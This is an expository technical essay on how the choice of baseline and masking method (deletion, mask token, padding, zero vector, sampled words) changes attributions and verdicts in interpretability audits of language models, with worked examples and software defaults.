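# How baseline and masking choices change the conclusions of attribution audits of language models

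## What an attribution audit measures and why it has to remove words

An attribution audit examines a language model one output at a time. The auditor takes an input and the model's output, calculates how much each input word contributed to that output, and concludes whether the model has a particular fault, such as penalising the names of a social group or relying on a word irrelevant to the task. The number for each word is its *attribution*, and the yes-or-no conclusion is the *verdict*.

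An auditor cannot read a word's contribution directly from the model, so the usual method is to compare the model's real output with its output when the word is missing. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this principle behind 26 explanation methods and traced it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. The second case is hard to construct with text because removing a word produces a different sentence, often an ungrammatical one. The auditor can delete the word, replace it with a special symbol or substitute another word, and the model may return a different score each time.

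### Tokens, models and scores

Language models compute with numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first splits the text into *tokens* from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, and rarer ones are split up. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for attribution, gives the example of "spending", which can be split into "sp" and "ending". The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, its *embedding*, and does all further computation on the embeddings. An auditor can therefore remove a word either by editing the text or by overwriting the embeddings of its tokens, for instance with zeros. To score whole words, an auditor also has to add up the scores of each word's tokens or remove those tokens together.

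*Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) compares the two main kinds of language model. A *masked language model*, such as BERT, learns by filling in words hidden behind a special mask token during training, and it can use the text on both sides of the gap. An *autoregressive model*, such as Llama or Qwen, predicts the next token from those before it, and generates text by repeating this step one token at a time. The difference matters for an audit because the mask token appears throughout a masked model's training, whereas an autoregressive model usually has no such token.

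Developers usually turn either kind into a classifier by adding a small output layer and training the model on labelled examples. With a large autoregressive model, they may instead ask for the label in the prompt. A classifier computes a raw number, the logit, for every possible label, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The *score* in an audit is the logit or the probability of one label. For generated text, Captum uses the log-probability of a chosen output string, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

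*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, includes this choice in the first of ten items that a study should report. The choice matters because when a probability is already close to one, a word can change the logit a good deal and the probability hardly at all.

### Where the baseline enters

Here $f(x)$ is the score of an input $x$ with $d$ words, and $x_S$ is an *altered input* in which only the words in the set $S$ are left in place. The *removal method* is the rule for handling the other words: they can be deleted, hidden from the rest of the network, or replaced with a mask token, a padding token (the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length), a zero vector, or other words. The *baseline*, $b$ in the formulas below, is the input or value that represents absence. The choice of baseline determines what the real input is compared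 with, and many altered inputs are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the model's training data.

An invented example helps distinguish the methods. Suppose a sentiment classifier's score is the probability it assigns to the label "positive". The score is 0.10 for the review "not good", 0.90 for "good" alone, 0.40 for "not" alone, and 0.50 when both words are removed.

*Occlusion*, which Captum offers as "feature ablation", is the score with the word minus the score without it:

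$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{N\setminus\{i\}})$$

where $N$ is the set of all words. The baseline sits in the second term, at position $i$. For "not" the result is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and for "good" it is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words, phrases, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units inside the network. It also looked for cases in which erasure improved the model's decision, as a sign that the model had been attending to the wrong thing. Occlusion is cheap, at one extra run of the model per word, but it removes words one at a time. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful" and either would settle the matter, removing one changes little, and both words get a score near zero.

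*Integrated gradients* comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input number changes slightly. The method starts at the baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input, and accumulates the gradients on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

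The baseline sets the starting point of the path and the difference $x_i - b_i$ that multiplies the integral. It also sets the total, because the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(b)$. Since tokens are discrete and have no gradient, the $x_i$ are embedding dimensions, and the auditor adds up their attributions to get a score for each token. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as the baseline for text. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and most points along the path are vectors that don't correspond to any word.

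An example from Sarpong and Commey shows how much attributions depend on the baseline, even when each is correct for its own baseline. Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ and the input $(1,1)$. From the baseline $(0,0)$, both features rise together along the path and get ½ each. From the baseline $(1,0)$, only the second feature changes, so the first gets 0 and the second gets 1.

*Shapley values* take their name from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on them. Here the players are words. Starting from an input with every word absent, one puts the words back in some order and notes how much the score changes as each arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all orders:

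$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f(x_S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. In the example, "good" contributes 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 when added first and 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30 when added second, for an average of +0.05. The average for "not" is −0.45. The two averages sum to −0.40, which is the value for the full review minus the value for the empty one.

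Every term here except the score of the full input depends on the baseline. A 20-word sentence has more than a million subsets, so programs sample orders instead of trying every subset, but each sample still requires running the model on inputs with many words missing. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that write the score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions they consider desirable. One of these is that the contributions add up to the model's score. The proof does not specify what $f(x_S)$ should be, as Sarpong and Commey point out, so it does not settle how to remove words.

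Lundberg and Lee define the model's output on $S$ as its average output over all inputs that share the words in $S$, because most models cannot take an input with missing words. That average is hard to compute, so they allow two approximations. The first fills the gaps with values drawn without regard to the words that remain. In general, this gives the exact average only if the features are independent of one another, which the words of a sentence are not. The second approximation is cruder and fills each gap with a single average value.

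*LIME* fits a simple model to the behaviour of the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text. It draws random subsets of the words, runs the classifier on each reduced text, gives more weight to texts close to the original, and fits a linear formula to the resulting scores. The formula is $g(z') = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z'_i$, where $z'_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The weights $w_i$ are the attributions, and LIME picks them to minimise

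$$\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is the altered input that corresponds to $z'$, $\pi_x(z)$ is its closeness to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty that limits how many words the explanation may use. The baseline determines what text replaces each 0 when $z'$ is converted to $z$. Apart from the original prediction, all of LIME's information about the model comes from altered inputs.

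If the full review in the example has weight 1, each single word has weight 0.5 and the empty text has weight 0.1, the fit without a penalty gives "not" −0.66 and "good" −0.16. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular choice of weights, also without a penalty, makes LIME return Shapley values.

The word "good" has scored −0.30, +0.05 and −0.16 from the same four outputs of the same classifier. Some disagreement between audits is unrelated to how the auditor removed words, so a fair test of the removal method has to hold the attribution method fixed.

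### Gradients, attention and the tests that bring removal back

Some popular scores, such as the plain gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$, use no explicit baseline. The gradient is the slope of $f$ at the real input, and it can be zero even for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output is due to $x$. They conclude that attribution needs a baseline.

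Attention weights are the other common case. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, they determine how much each token's representation draws on every other token. The model computes them while making its prediction, and they look like importance scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise the objection that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so a large weight is weak evidence that the word mattered.

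Anyone who uses such scores has to show that they are *faithful*, meaning that they reflect what the model used to reach its output. An explanation can look sensible to a human reader and still be wrong about the model. Jumelet notes that faithfulness is hard to check, because nobody would need the explanation if the model's inner workings were known. Researchers usually test it indirectly, by removing the words that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the model's output score falls. An auditor can compute gradient and attention scores without choosing a removal method, but has to choose one to test them this way.

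DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the supporting evidence, set out two such measures and applied them to gradients, attention and LIME alike. Let $r$ be the words an explanation ranks as most important. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the score when those words go, and *sufficiency* compares the full score with the score when only those words stay:

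- comprehensiveness = $f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$, for example 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60
- sufficiency = $f(x) - f(r \text{ alone})$, for example 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value means that the chosen words alone nearly reproduce the model's score on the full text.

Both measures need a cut-off for how many words count as "most important". DeYoung and colleagues use the average length of the human-marked evidence in each dataset, and also report a version that averages over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. At the 10 per cent cut-off, auditors remove a tenth of the text to measure comprehensiveness and nine tenths to measure sufficiency, so the sufficiency score depends far more on what replaces the removed words.

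The test can also favour one method by construction. If $r$ is a single word, comprehensiveness is the same subtraction as occlusion. If the test and the method also remove words in the same way, occlusion will always pick the word with the highest comprehensiveness, so its top score is not evidence that it explains the model better.

### From scores to a verdict

An audit requires choosing a model and one of its scores, an attribution method, a removal method and a threshold, and the verdict follows from these choices. Covert and colleagues treat the model behaviour under study, the way of removing features and the way of summarising their influence as independent, so any combination is possible. The auditor adds the threshold, which may be based on a score's sign (whether the word's score is negative), its rank (whether the word is among the top three) or its size.

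Because a verdict has only two values, a modest change in an earlier step can reverse it. Suppose an auditor decides that a negative score for "good" means the classifier counts the word against the review. With occlusion by deletion, the score was −0.30, so the verdict is yes. If the auditor instead replaces "good" with a padding token, the classifier might return 0.05 instead of 0.40. The score would then be 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05, and the verdict would be no for the same model and the same review. How often this happens in real audits is an empirical question.

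Three kinds of verdict matter here. The first concerns social bias, meaning whether the output depends on a *sensitive token*, a word that names or signals a social group. Miglani and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a lawyer named Dave in Palm Coast, Florida, whose hobbies the model has to supply. Their code sets "Sarah" as the baseline for "Dave" and "Her" for "His", so the scores measure the effect of a man's name compared with a woman's, which a blank baseline would not measure.

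The second concerns reliance on a *shortcut*, a pattern that predicts the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME picked out words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that nobody should trust the classifier, however accurate it looked on held-out messages.

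The third kind concerns whether an explanation is faithful enough to rely on, or whether two attribution methods agree on which words matter. Measures such as comprehensiveness score faithfulness on a scale, and DeYoung and colleagues cite a proposal to judge it by degree rather than as a yes or no. But an auditor who has to choose between methods, or decide whether an explanation may go into a report, still has to choose a cutoff on that scale.

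## What each kind of baseline compares the input with

A cutoff on attribution scores means little unless the auditor knows what the scores compare. Asking why "not good" scored 0.10 means asking why it scored 0.10 rather than some other value, and the removal method determines that other value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes no sense until one has said what the input should be instead. Sarpong and Commey phrase this as "Compared to what?" and argue that every attribution method assumes some answer. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two disagreeing methods is correct, because the answer depends on which formal requirements one prefers.

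Suppose the auditor of the sentiment classifier replaces words with a mask token instead of deleting them. The classifier and the review stay the same, but the altered inputs are different texts and get different scores:

| | Deletion | Mask token |
|---|---|---|
| Score of "not good" | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score with only "good" kept | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Score with only "not" kept | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Score with neither word kept | 0.50 | 0.70 |
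| Shapley value of "good" | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Shapley value of "not" | −0.45 | −0.55 |

With the mask token, "good" adds 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15 when it is added first and 0.10 − 0.35 = −0.25 when it is added second, for an average of −0.05. An auditor who judges by the sign would conclude that "good" slightly raises the review's score under deletion and slightly lowers it under masking.

The scores for the single words changed by 0.05 each, and these changes cancel out in the calculation for "good". The whole reversal therefore comes from the text with neither word kept, which scores 0.50 when it is empty and 0.70 when it is two mask tokens. Occlusion never uses that text, so it gives "good" a negative score in both cases (−0.30 and −0.25).

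Both Shapley values are correct. One compares the review with an empty text, and the other with a text of two unknown words.

### The question behind each removal method

The table gives the question that each method answers when the auditor removes "not" from "not good".

| Removal method | How would the score change if... |
|---|---|
| Deletion | the whole text were "good"? |
| Mask token | some unspecified word stood before "good"? |
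| Padding token | filler stood before "good"? |
| Zero vector | the embedding of "not" were all zeros? |
| Average embedding | the embedding of "not" were the mean of the vocabulary? |
| Hiding from attention | no other position could draw on "not"? |
| Neutral word | the text were, for instance, "quite good"? |
| Words sampled from data | other words took the place of "not", averaged over many draws? |

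*Deletion* removes a word and closes the gap, so the text gets shorter and every later word moves up one position. The score reflects those changes as well as the loss of the word. These changes matter less when the deleted unit is a sentence or longer. Miglani and colleagues put four example reviews into a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a fifth. Their baseline was the same prompt without the examples, which someone might really write. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in the right answer, "Positive", including one that was positive (−0.28).

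A *mask token* keeps the length and the word positions. To a masked language model, it also shows that a word belongs there.

Software normally sets the network to ignore *padding*. If an auditor replaces a word in the middle of a sentence with padding and keeps that setting, the effect is the same as *hiding the word from attention*. The attention weights on that position become zero, the weights on the remaining tokens grow to make up the difference, and nothing takes the word's place. If the auditor turns the setting off, the network processes a padding embedding that it usually skips.

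The *zero vector* and the *average embedding* generally don't match the embedding of any word. An unweighted average over the vocabulary also gives a rare word fragment as much weight as "the".

A *neutral word* keeps the text readable, but somebody has to decide which word is neutral. "Quite good" and "hardly good" are both grammatical replacements for "not good", and they would give "not" very different scores. Miglani and colleagues recommend a baseline that fits the context. In their prompt about a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, replacing only the token "Palm" would produce a city that doesn't exist, so they treat "Palm Coast" as one unit and replace it with another city. Its score of +1.08 for the hobby "golfing" means that the model associates golf more strongly with Palm Coast than with the replacement city. The score doesn't measure how Palm Coast compares with mentioning no city.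 Audits for social bias use the same technique when they swap one identity term for another.

*Sampling* uses many replacement words instead of a single neutral one. Captum accepts a list of replacements or a function that draws them. For example, a sample of common first names can stand in for "Dave".

Each of these questions differs slightly from "did the model use this word?" *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) shows the difference with a small network that decides whether a string of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The network is right over 99 per cent of the time, so it must be counting both digits. Yet when its answer is "more 8s", a search for the smallest part of the input that preserves that answer returns a single 8, because the network gives the same answer for a lone 8. An auditor can often remove a word the model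 used without changing the output.

### Zero, mask or padding for integrated gradients

Integrated gradients needs a baseline with as many embeddings as the real text, which rules out deletion. Sundararajan and colleagues say the model's score at the baseline should be near zero, so that the attributions add up to about the input's whole score. They also say the baseline should carry no signal of its own, which a near-zero score doesn't guarantee. For example, one can alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that it scores zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from it may contain traces of the altered picture.

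The near-zero condition suits a classifier with many labels but can mislead when there are only two, because a probability near zero for "positive" means the model is almost certain of "negative". A neutral probability would be 0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector as a baseline for text by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so that in the limit an unimportant word has an embedding of zero. They concede that, unlike a black image, the zero vector is not a valid input. They tested two text models, a question classifier and a translation system, both built before transformers became standard. BERT adds a position vector to each word embedding and then rescales the sum, so zeroing the word embedding leaves the position vector, rescaled to full size. The argument from small embeddings is therefore weaker for BERT.

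De Cao and colleagues object that zeroing a word assumes the zero vector carries no information. They instead learn a baseline vector, training it together with a small network that hides as many tokens as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original.

The case for the mask token comes from Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. He argues that the padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Training has taught the mask token to replace any word, which should ideally place it about equally close to all of them. Enguehard tested both baselines on three models and three sets of English film reviews. One of the methods he compared was discretized integrated gradients, a variant by Sanyal and Ren that passes through the embeddings of real words on its way from the baseline to the input. The comprehensiveness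 scores on SST2, a set of single sentences from reviews, were as follows (higher is better):

| Model | Padding: standard | Padding: discretized | Mask: standard | Mask: discretized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.310 | 0.445 | 0.384 |
| RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.249 | 0.405 | 0.263 |
| BERT | 0.235 | 0.292 | 0.345 | 0.287 |

In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the discretized variant had higher comprehensiveness than standard integrated gradients with padding and lower comprehensiveness with the mask token. The choice of baseline therefore determines which of the two methods looks better. Enguehard's own method, which moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real value while keeping the others fixed, varied less between baselines. On SST2 with DistilBERT it scored 0.466 with padding and 0.473 with the mask token, although on longer reviews with RoBERTa it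 scored 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with the mask token.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer the mask token, because it brings the model's output closer to zero. They measured the output on texts containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. For a text of one token, neither output was close to zero (1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding). With mask tokens, the output was 0.48 at 10 tokens, 0.05 at 25 and 0.07 at 100, while with padding it was 0.97, 0.80 and 1.12. For models without a mask token, such as GPT, they suggest the zero vector or padding.

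They suspect that padding does badly because training has changed its embedding, while Enguehard objects to padding because training has not changed it. These explanations can't both be true of the same model, and an auditor can check whether the embedding changed by comparing it before and after training.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, reached the opposite result. Their model, BERTAgent, is a version of RoBERTa that rates how much a text expresses agency (the pursuit of goals). Ratings can be positive or negative, so an output of zero is neutral. They compared zero, mask, padding and average-embedding baselines, with 300 steps along the path, on 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from stories about verbal abuse and 300 very short tweets.

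The four baselines gave very similar curves, so the choice made little difference overall. But the mask token was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness, and on sufficiency when only a small share of the words was kept. These differences were statistically significant. The other three baselines were practically equal. The zero vector gave the output closest to zero at nearly every text length, except for part of the range between 10 and 20 tokens, where padding and the average embedding came closer.

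The mask token had the lowest approximation error, which measures how far the sum of the computed attributions is from $f(x) - f(b)$, the value it should equal in theory. The zero vector's error was slightly higher, and padding and the average embedding had the highest errors. Despite its low error, the mask token gave the least faithful explanations. Aghababaei and colleagues chose the zero vector.

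The type of model cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Enguehard's tests included RoBERTa, where the mask token raised comprehensiveness from 0.227 to 0.405. The studies also differ in the task the model was trained for, the number of steps (50 against 300) and the texts. A faithfulness test may also favour a baseline if the test replaces words with that baseline's token. On this evidence, no baseline is best for all models. An auditor would have to measure the audited model's output at each candidate baseline and report whether the verdict holds for more than one.

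### Should replacements fit the words that remain?

An auditor who samples replacement words has to decide where to draw them from. Take "the film was not good" with "good" removed. *Interventional* sampling ignores the remaining words, so it might produce "the film was not Tuesday". *Conditional* sampling draws only words that could follow in that context, such as "bad", "long" or "funny". Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, write the two as averages:

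$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ are the words that stay, $x'_{\bar S}$ are the replacements for the others, and $v(S)$ replaces $f(x_S)$ in the Shapley formula. The vertical bar in the second expression means that the replacements depend on the words that stay.

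Interventional sampling varies by degree. Jumelet and Zuidema draw words by their frequency in the whole corpus, by their frequency at that position in a sentence, or together from a real text. Sarpong and Commey note that a fixed baseline, such as the zero vector, is the extreme case because every draw is the same.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional average and used interventional sampling only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with interventional sampling instead. Their example is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which ignores its second feature. In the data, the two features are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the conditional Shapley values are ¼ for each feature, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. The interventional values are ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. A weaker correlation reduces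 the conditional value of the unused feature but doesn't remove it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same model with features that agree only some of the time. If they agree in 80 per cent of cases, the unused feature still gets 0.15.

The same can happen with words. Suppose a classifier responds only to "superb", and every review in the corpus that names a certain director also contains "superb". When the auditor removes "superb" and keeps the director's name, conditional sampling puts "superb" back. The name then gets credit, and the auditor could conclude that the model relies on it.

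Janzing and colleagues argue on causal grounds that attribution should describe what a function does when someone changes its inputs. Their reasoning is that a program's inputs cause its output, and an auditor can set one input without changing the rest, even if the inputs are correlated in the world.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that training does not control how a neural network behaves on impossible inputs. Attribution should therefore use only realistic inputs, which they call the data manifold. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to answer "dog" whenever a picture has many random black pixels. If the auditor removes pixels by blackening them, the explanation of a dog picture partly describes the classifier's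 response to black pixels. The score of 0.70 for two mask tokens in the "not good" example could be a similar artefact.

Frye and colleagues support their view with two experiments on tabular data. In one, they generated data points with 20 features and made 1 per cent of the points outliers by shifting the first five features. A detector found the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation had to rank those five features highest. Interventional explanations did not in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

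In the other experiment, they trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the entry for sex. The new network made the same predictions as the old one on 98.5 per cent of the data, but its interventional Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks. An auditor using interventional values would have passed the new network even though its predictions had barely changed.

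Supporters of interventional sampling can answer that the zero is accurate, because the new network makes little use of the sex entry and gets the same information from other columns. The two sides are then judging different claims, one that the model uses the sex entry and the other that its decisions vary with sex.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between interventional and conditional sampling the "indirect influence" debate and finds serious problems on both sides. Interventional sampling runs the model on out-of-distribution inputs. Conditional sampling needs a second model of how the features are related. For text, this second model is also a language model, so its errors and tendencies affect the attribution. Another drawback, which Frye and colleagues prove, is that conditional values are the same for every perfectly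 accurate model, however differently the models work inside, because the values describe how the features in the data predict the label.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of value, and set the top features to their average one by one, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features high that the model hardly used. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. This was because the model used one gene from each group of similar genes, and conditional values also gave credit to the others in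 the group.

Chen and colleagues conclude that interventional values are the better choice for most explanations, where the aim is to explain the model itself. But their loan model was a logistic regression, which computes log odds with the same linear formula on impossible inputs as on real ones. That makes it the easiest case for interventional sampling, and a language model is not guaranteed to treat impossible inputs the same way it treats real ones.

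In an audit of text, the choice between conditional and interventional sampling can depend on the claim being made. Conditional sampling can wrongly support a claim about the model's function, that its output depends on a word being in the input, because it can give credit to words the model ignores. Interventional sampling can miss a fact about the model's behaviour, that its decisions vary with a word on realistic text. It is difficult to check either kind of result against known answers. Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, so they knew which grammatical rules the networks had to be using. They then tested how well methods that score pairs of symbols recovered those rules under different baselines. Some combinations of method and baseline succeeded, but performance varied widely, and the results may not carry over to English.

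### What the software does by default

An auditor who doesn't choose a baseline gets the one the software's developers chose. For text entered as tokens, Captum uses token number 0 by default, which its documentation describes as "commonly used for unknown token". Captum's *Layer Attribution* page, which covers methods for layers inside the network, also lists zero as the default for every input.

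With a default baseline of 0, the same code can compare the input with different things, depending on the tokenizer. Token 0 is padding in BERT, the marker that opens a text in RoBERTa, an unknown word in Llama 2 and an exclamation mark in GPT-2. If the auditor supplies embeddings instead of token numbers, the baseline is the zero vector.

By default, SHAP replaces missing words with the tokenizer's own mask token. If the tokenizer has none, SHAP uses an ellipsis instead, with a single ellipsis for a run of several missing words. The same settings therefore remove words differently for a BERT model, whose tokenizer has a mask token, and a GPT model, whose tokenizer does not.

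By default, LIME's text explainer deletes every occurrence of a word at once. If the auditor asks it to treat each occurrence separately, it replaces each deleted word with the invented string "UNKWORDZ". Inseq, a library built on Captum, used the unknown token as its baseline, and a developer said on GitHub that the library did not yet support setting a different one.

Captum's default is in tension with its own developers' advice, since Miglani and colleagues warn that deleting tokens or replacing them with padding may produce inputs outside the natural range of text. Differing defaults also make tools harder to compare. On the same BERT classifier, LIME deletes words, SHAP masks them and Captum's integrated gradients starts from padding, so a disagreement among the three may come from the attribution method, the baseline or both.

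## What makes an altered input out of distribution, and how this is measured

Attributions from any tool reveal a model's normal behaviour only if the model handles altered inputs much as it handles ordinary text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) call an input out of distribution if it does not come from the model's training distribution. For a model that has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further for one task, the relevant distribution is that of the fine-tuning data.

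The same text can be in distribution for one model and out of distribution for another. A sentence with one mask token is ordinary for BERT as first trained, but not for a BERT sentiment classifier fine-tuned on reviews without mask tokens. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) say they think a model is likely to forget the mask token during fine-tuning. They also note that masked language models usually train with only 12 or 15 per cent of tokens masked, while faithfulness tests mask anything from none to all of them.

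*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so its mask token came to represent "no information at this position". Autoregressive models have no such token, and they never learn in training to treat a zero embedding or padding as missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) nevertheless puts a mask token into prompts for large language models, assuming that it introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. By the definition above, this assumption holds only for models trained with the token.

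The definition also allows inputs to be out of distribution to different degrees. Almost any new sentence is absent from the training data, so an auditor needs to measure how unusual an altered input is for the model and whether that unusualness changes the score.

### Three reasons why a score changes

Suppose a classifier gives a review a score of 0.90 for "positive", and 0.40 after the auditor masks three words. Some of the drop may come from *lost information*, because the three words were evidence and a lower score is reasonable without them. Some may be a *reaction to strange input*, an arbitrary change in score on a kind of text absent from the training data. The rest may be *missingness bias*, a systematic shift that the removal method causes across many texts, for example towards "negative".

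The conditional average $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$, which is the mean score over words that could plausibly fill the gaps, gives a rough way to divide up the change:

$$f(x) - f(x_S) = \underbrace{\big[f(x) - v_{\text{cond}}(S)\big]}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{\big[v_{\text{cond}}(S) - f(x_S)\big]}_{\text{effect of the removal method}}$$

If the average is 0.70, lost information accounts for 0.20 of the drop and the removal method for 0.30. We can't tell from one review whether the 0.30 is erratic or systematic. If the removal method's contribution is positive for some reviews and negative for others, it adds noise that largely cancels out over a big sample. If it is positive for nearly all of them, the classifier has a missingness bias, which a bigger sample won't remove. The accuracy of this split depends on the quality of the fillers that the second language model proposes.

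Masking can change a model's prediction even when it removes no relevant information. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". Blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

An altered input can be in distribution and still be a poor stand-in for "the same text without this word". For example, deleting "never" from "The film was never dull" leaves "The film was dull", and the score falls from 0.85 to 0.08. The new sentence would pass any test for unusual input, but it makes the opposite claim. If the plausible fillers for the gap ("never", "rather", "very") give an average score of 0.20, lost information explains 0.65 of the 0.77 drop, and the new meaning explains the other 0.12.

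Missingness bias can also occur when the altered input looks ordinary. If short reviews in the training data were mostly negative, deleting words would push scores towards "negative" even if every shortened review read naturally.

Removing part of an input can also take away less information than the auditor intended. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that cutting an object out of a picture along its outline can leave a hole whose shape reveals the object. In text, a row of four mask tokens suggests a long or rare name. The model's score may then stay the same, and the auditor will underestimate how much the model relies on the name.

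Removing part of an input can also change how the tokenizer splits the rest. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) discusses DNA models audited by replacing one letter at a time with N, the symbol for an unknown letter. For HyenaDNA, the score then measures the response to the missing letter. DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, so the replacement also changes the number of tokens and how they divide the sequence, and the score combines the effect of this change with the effect of the missing letter. An auditor who edits characters in ordinary text has the same problem, and can avoid it by removing whole tokens and matching the amount of text removed across models.

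Removing tokens also shifts the model's attention, which can account for part of the change in score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) proposes running the model twice on each altered input, once with recalculated attention weights and once with the weights from the original text. In the second run, the output changes mainly because the content of the removed tokens is gone, so comparing the two runs shows how much of the change comes from shifted attention. But the run with fixed weights is artificial too, because it combines the attention pattern of one text with the content of another.

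### Why strange inputs might mislead the reader

Before Hase and colleagues, the most concrete objection to strange inputs came from Hooker and colleagues, who said that one cannot tell whether performance falls because information is missing or because the input distribution has shifted. Hase and colleagues find this too weak. For a single trained model, they say, the cause is clear: someone replaced the features and the output changed. Asking what would have happened had the altered input been in distribution means asking about a different model with different training. Their own argument is about what people take an explanation to tell them:

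1. An attribution depends on the model's outputs for altered inputs.
2. People expect an attribution to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence for or against a decision. On this view, it should depend on the training data and the training procedure, and not on chance.
3. Altered inputs generally contain values that were not in the training data, such as a mask token.
4. The training data therefore don't settle the model's output on these inputs. It depends largely on the model's prior (the tendencies that its design and settings give it before training) and on the random numbers that initialise its weights.
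5. Attributions based on these outputs therefore convey something other than what people expect. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

They illustrate the fourth premise with a BERT model trained to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking any of these words leaves the same input, a single mask token. Every attribution therefore subtracts the model's score for that token, but the model was never trained to score it. The same reasoning applies to comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

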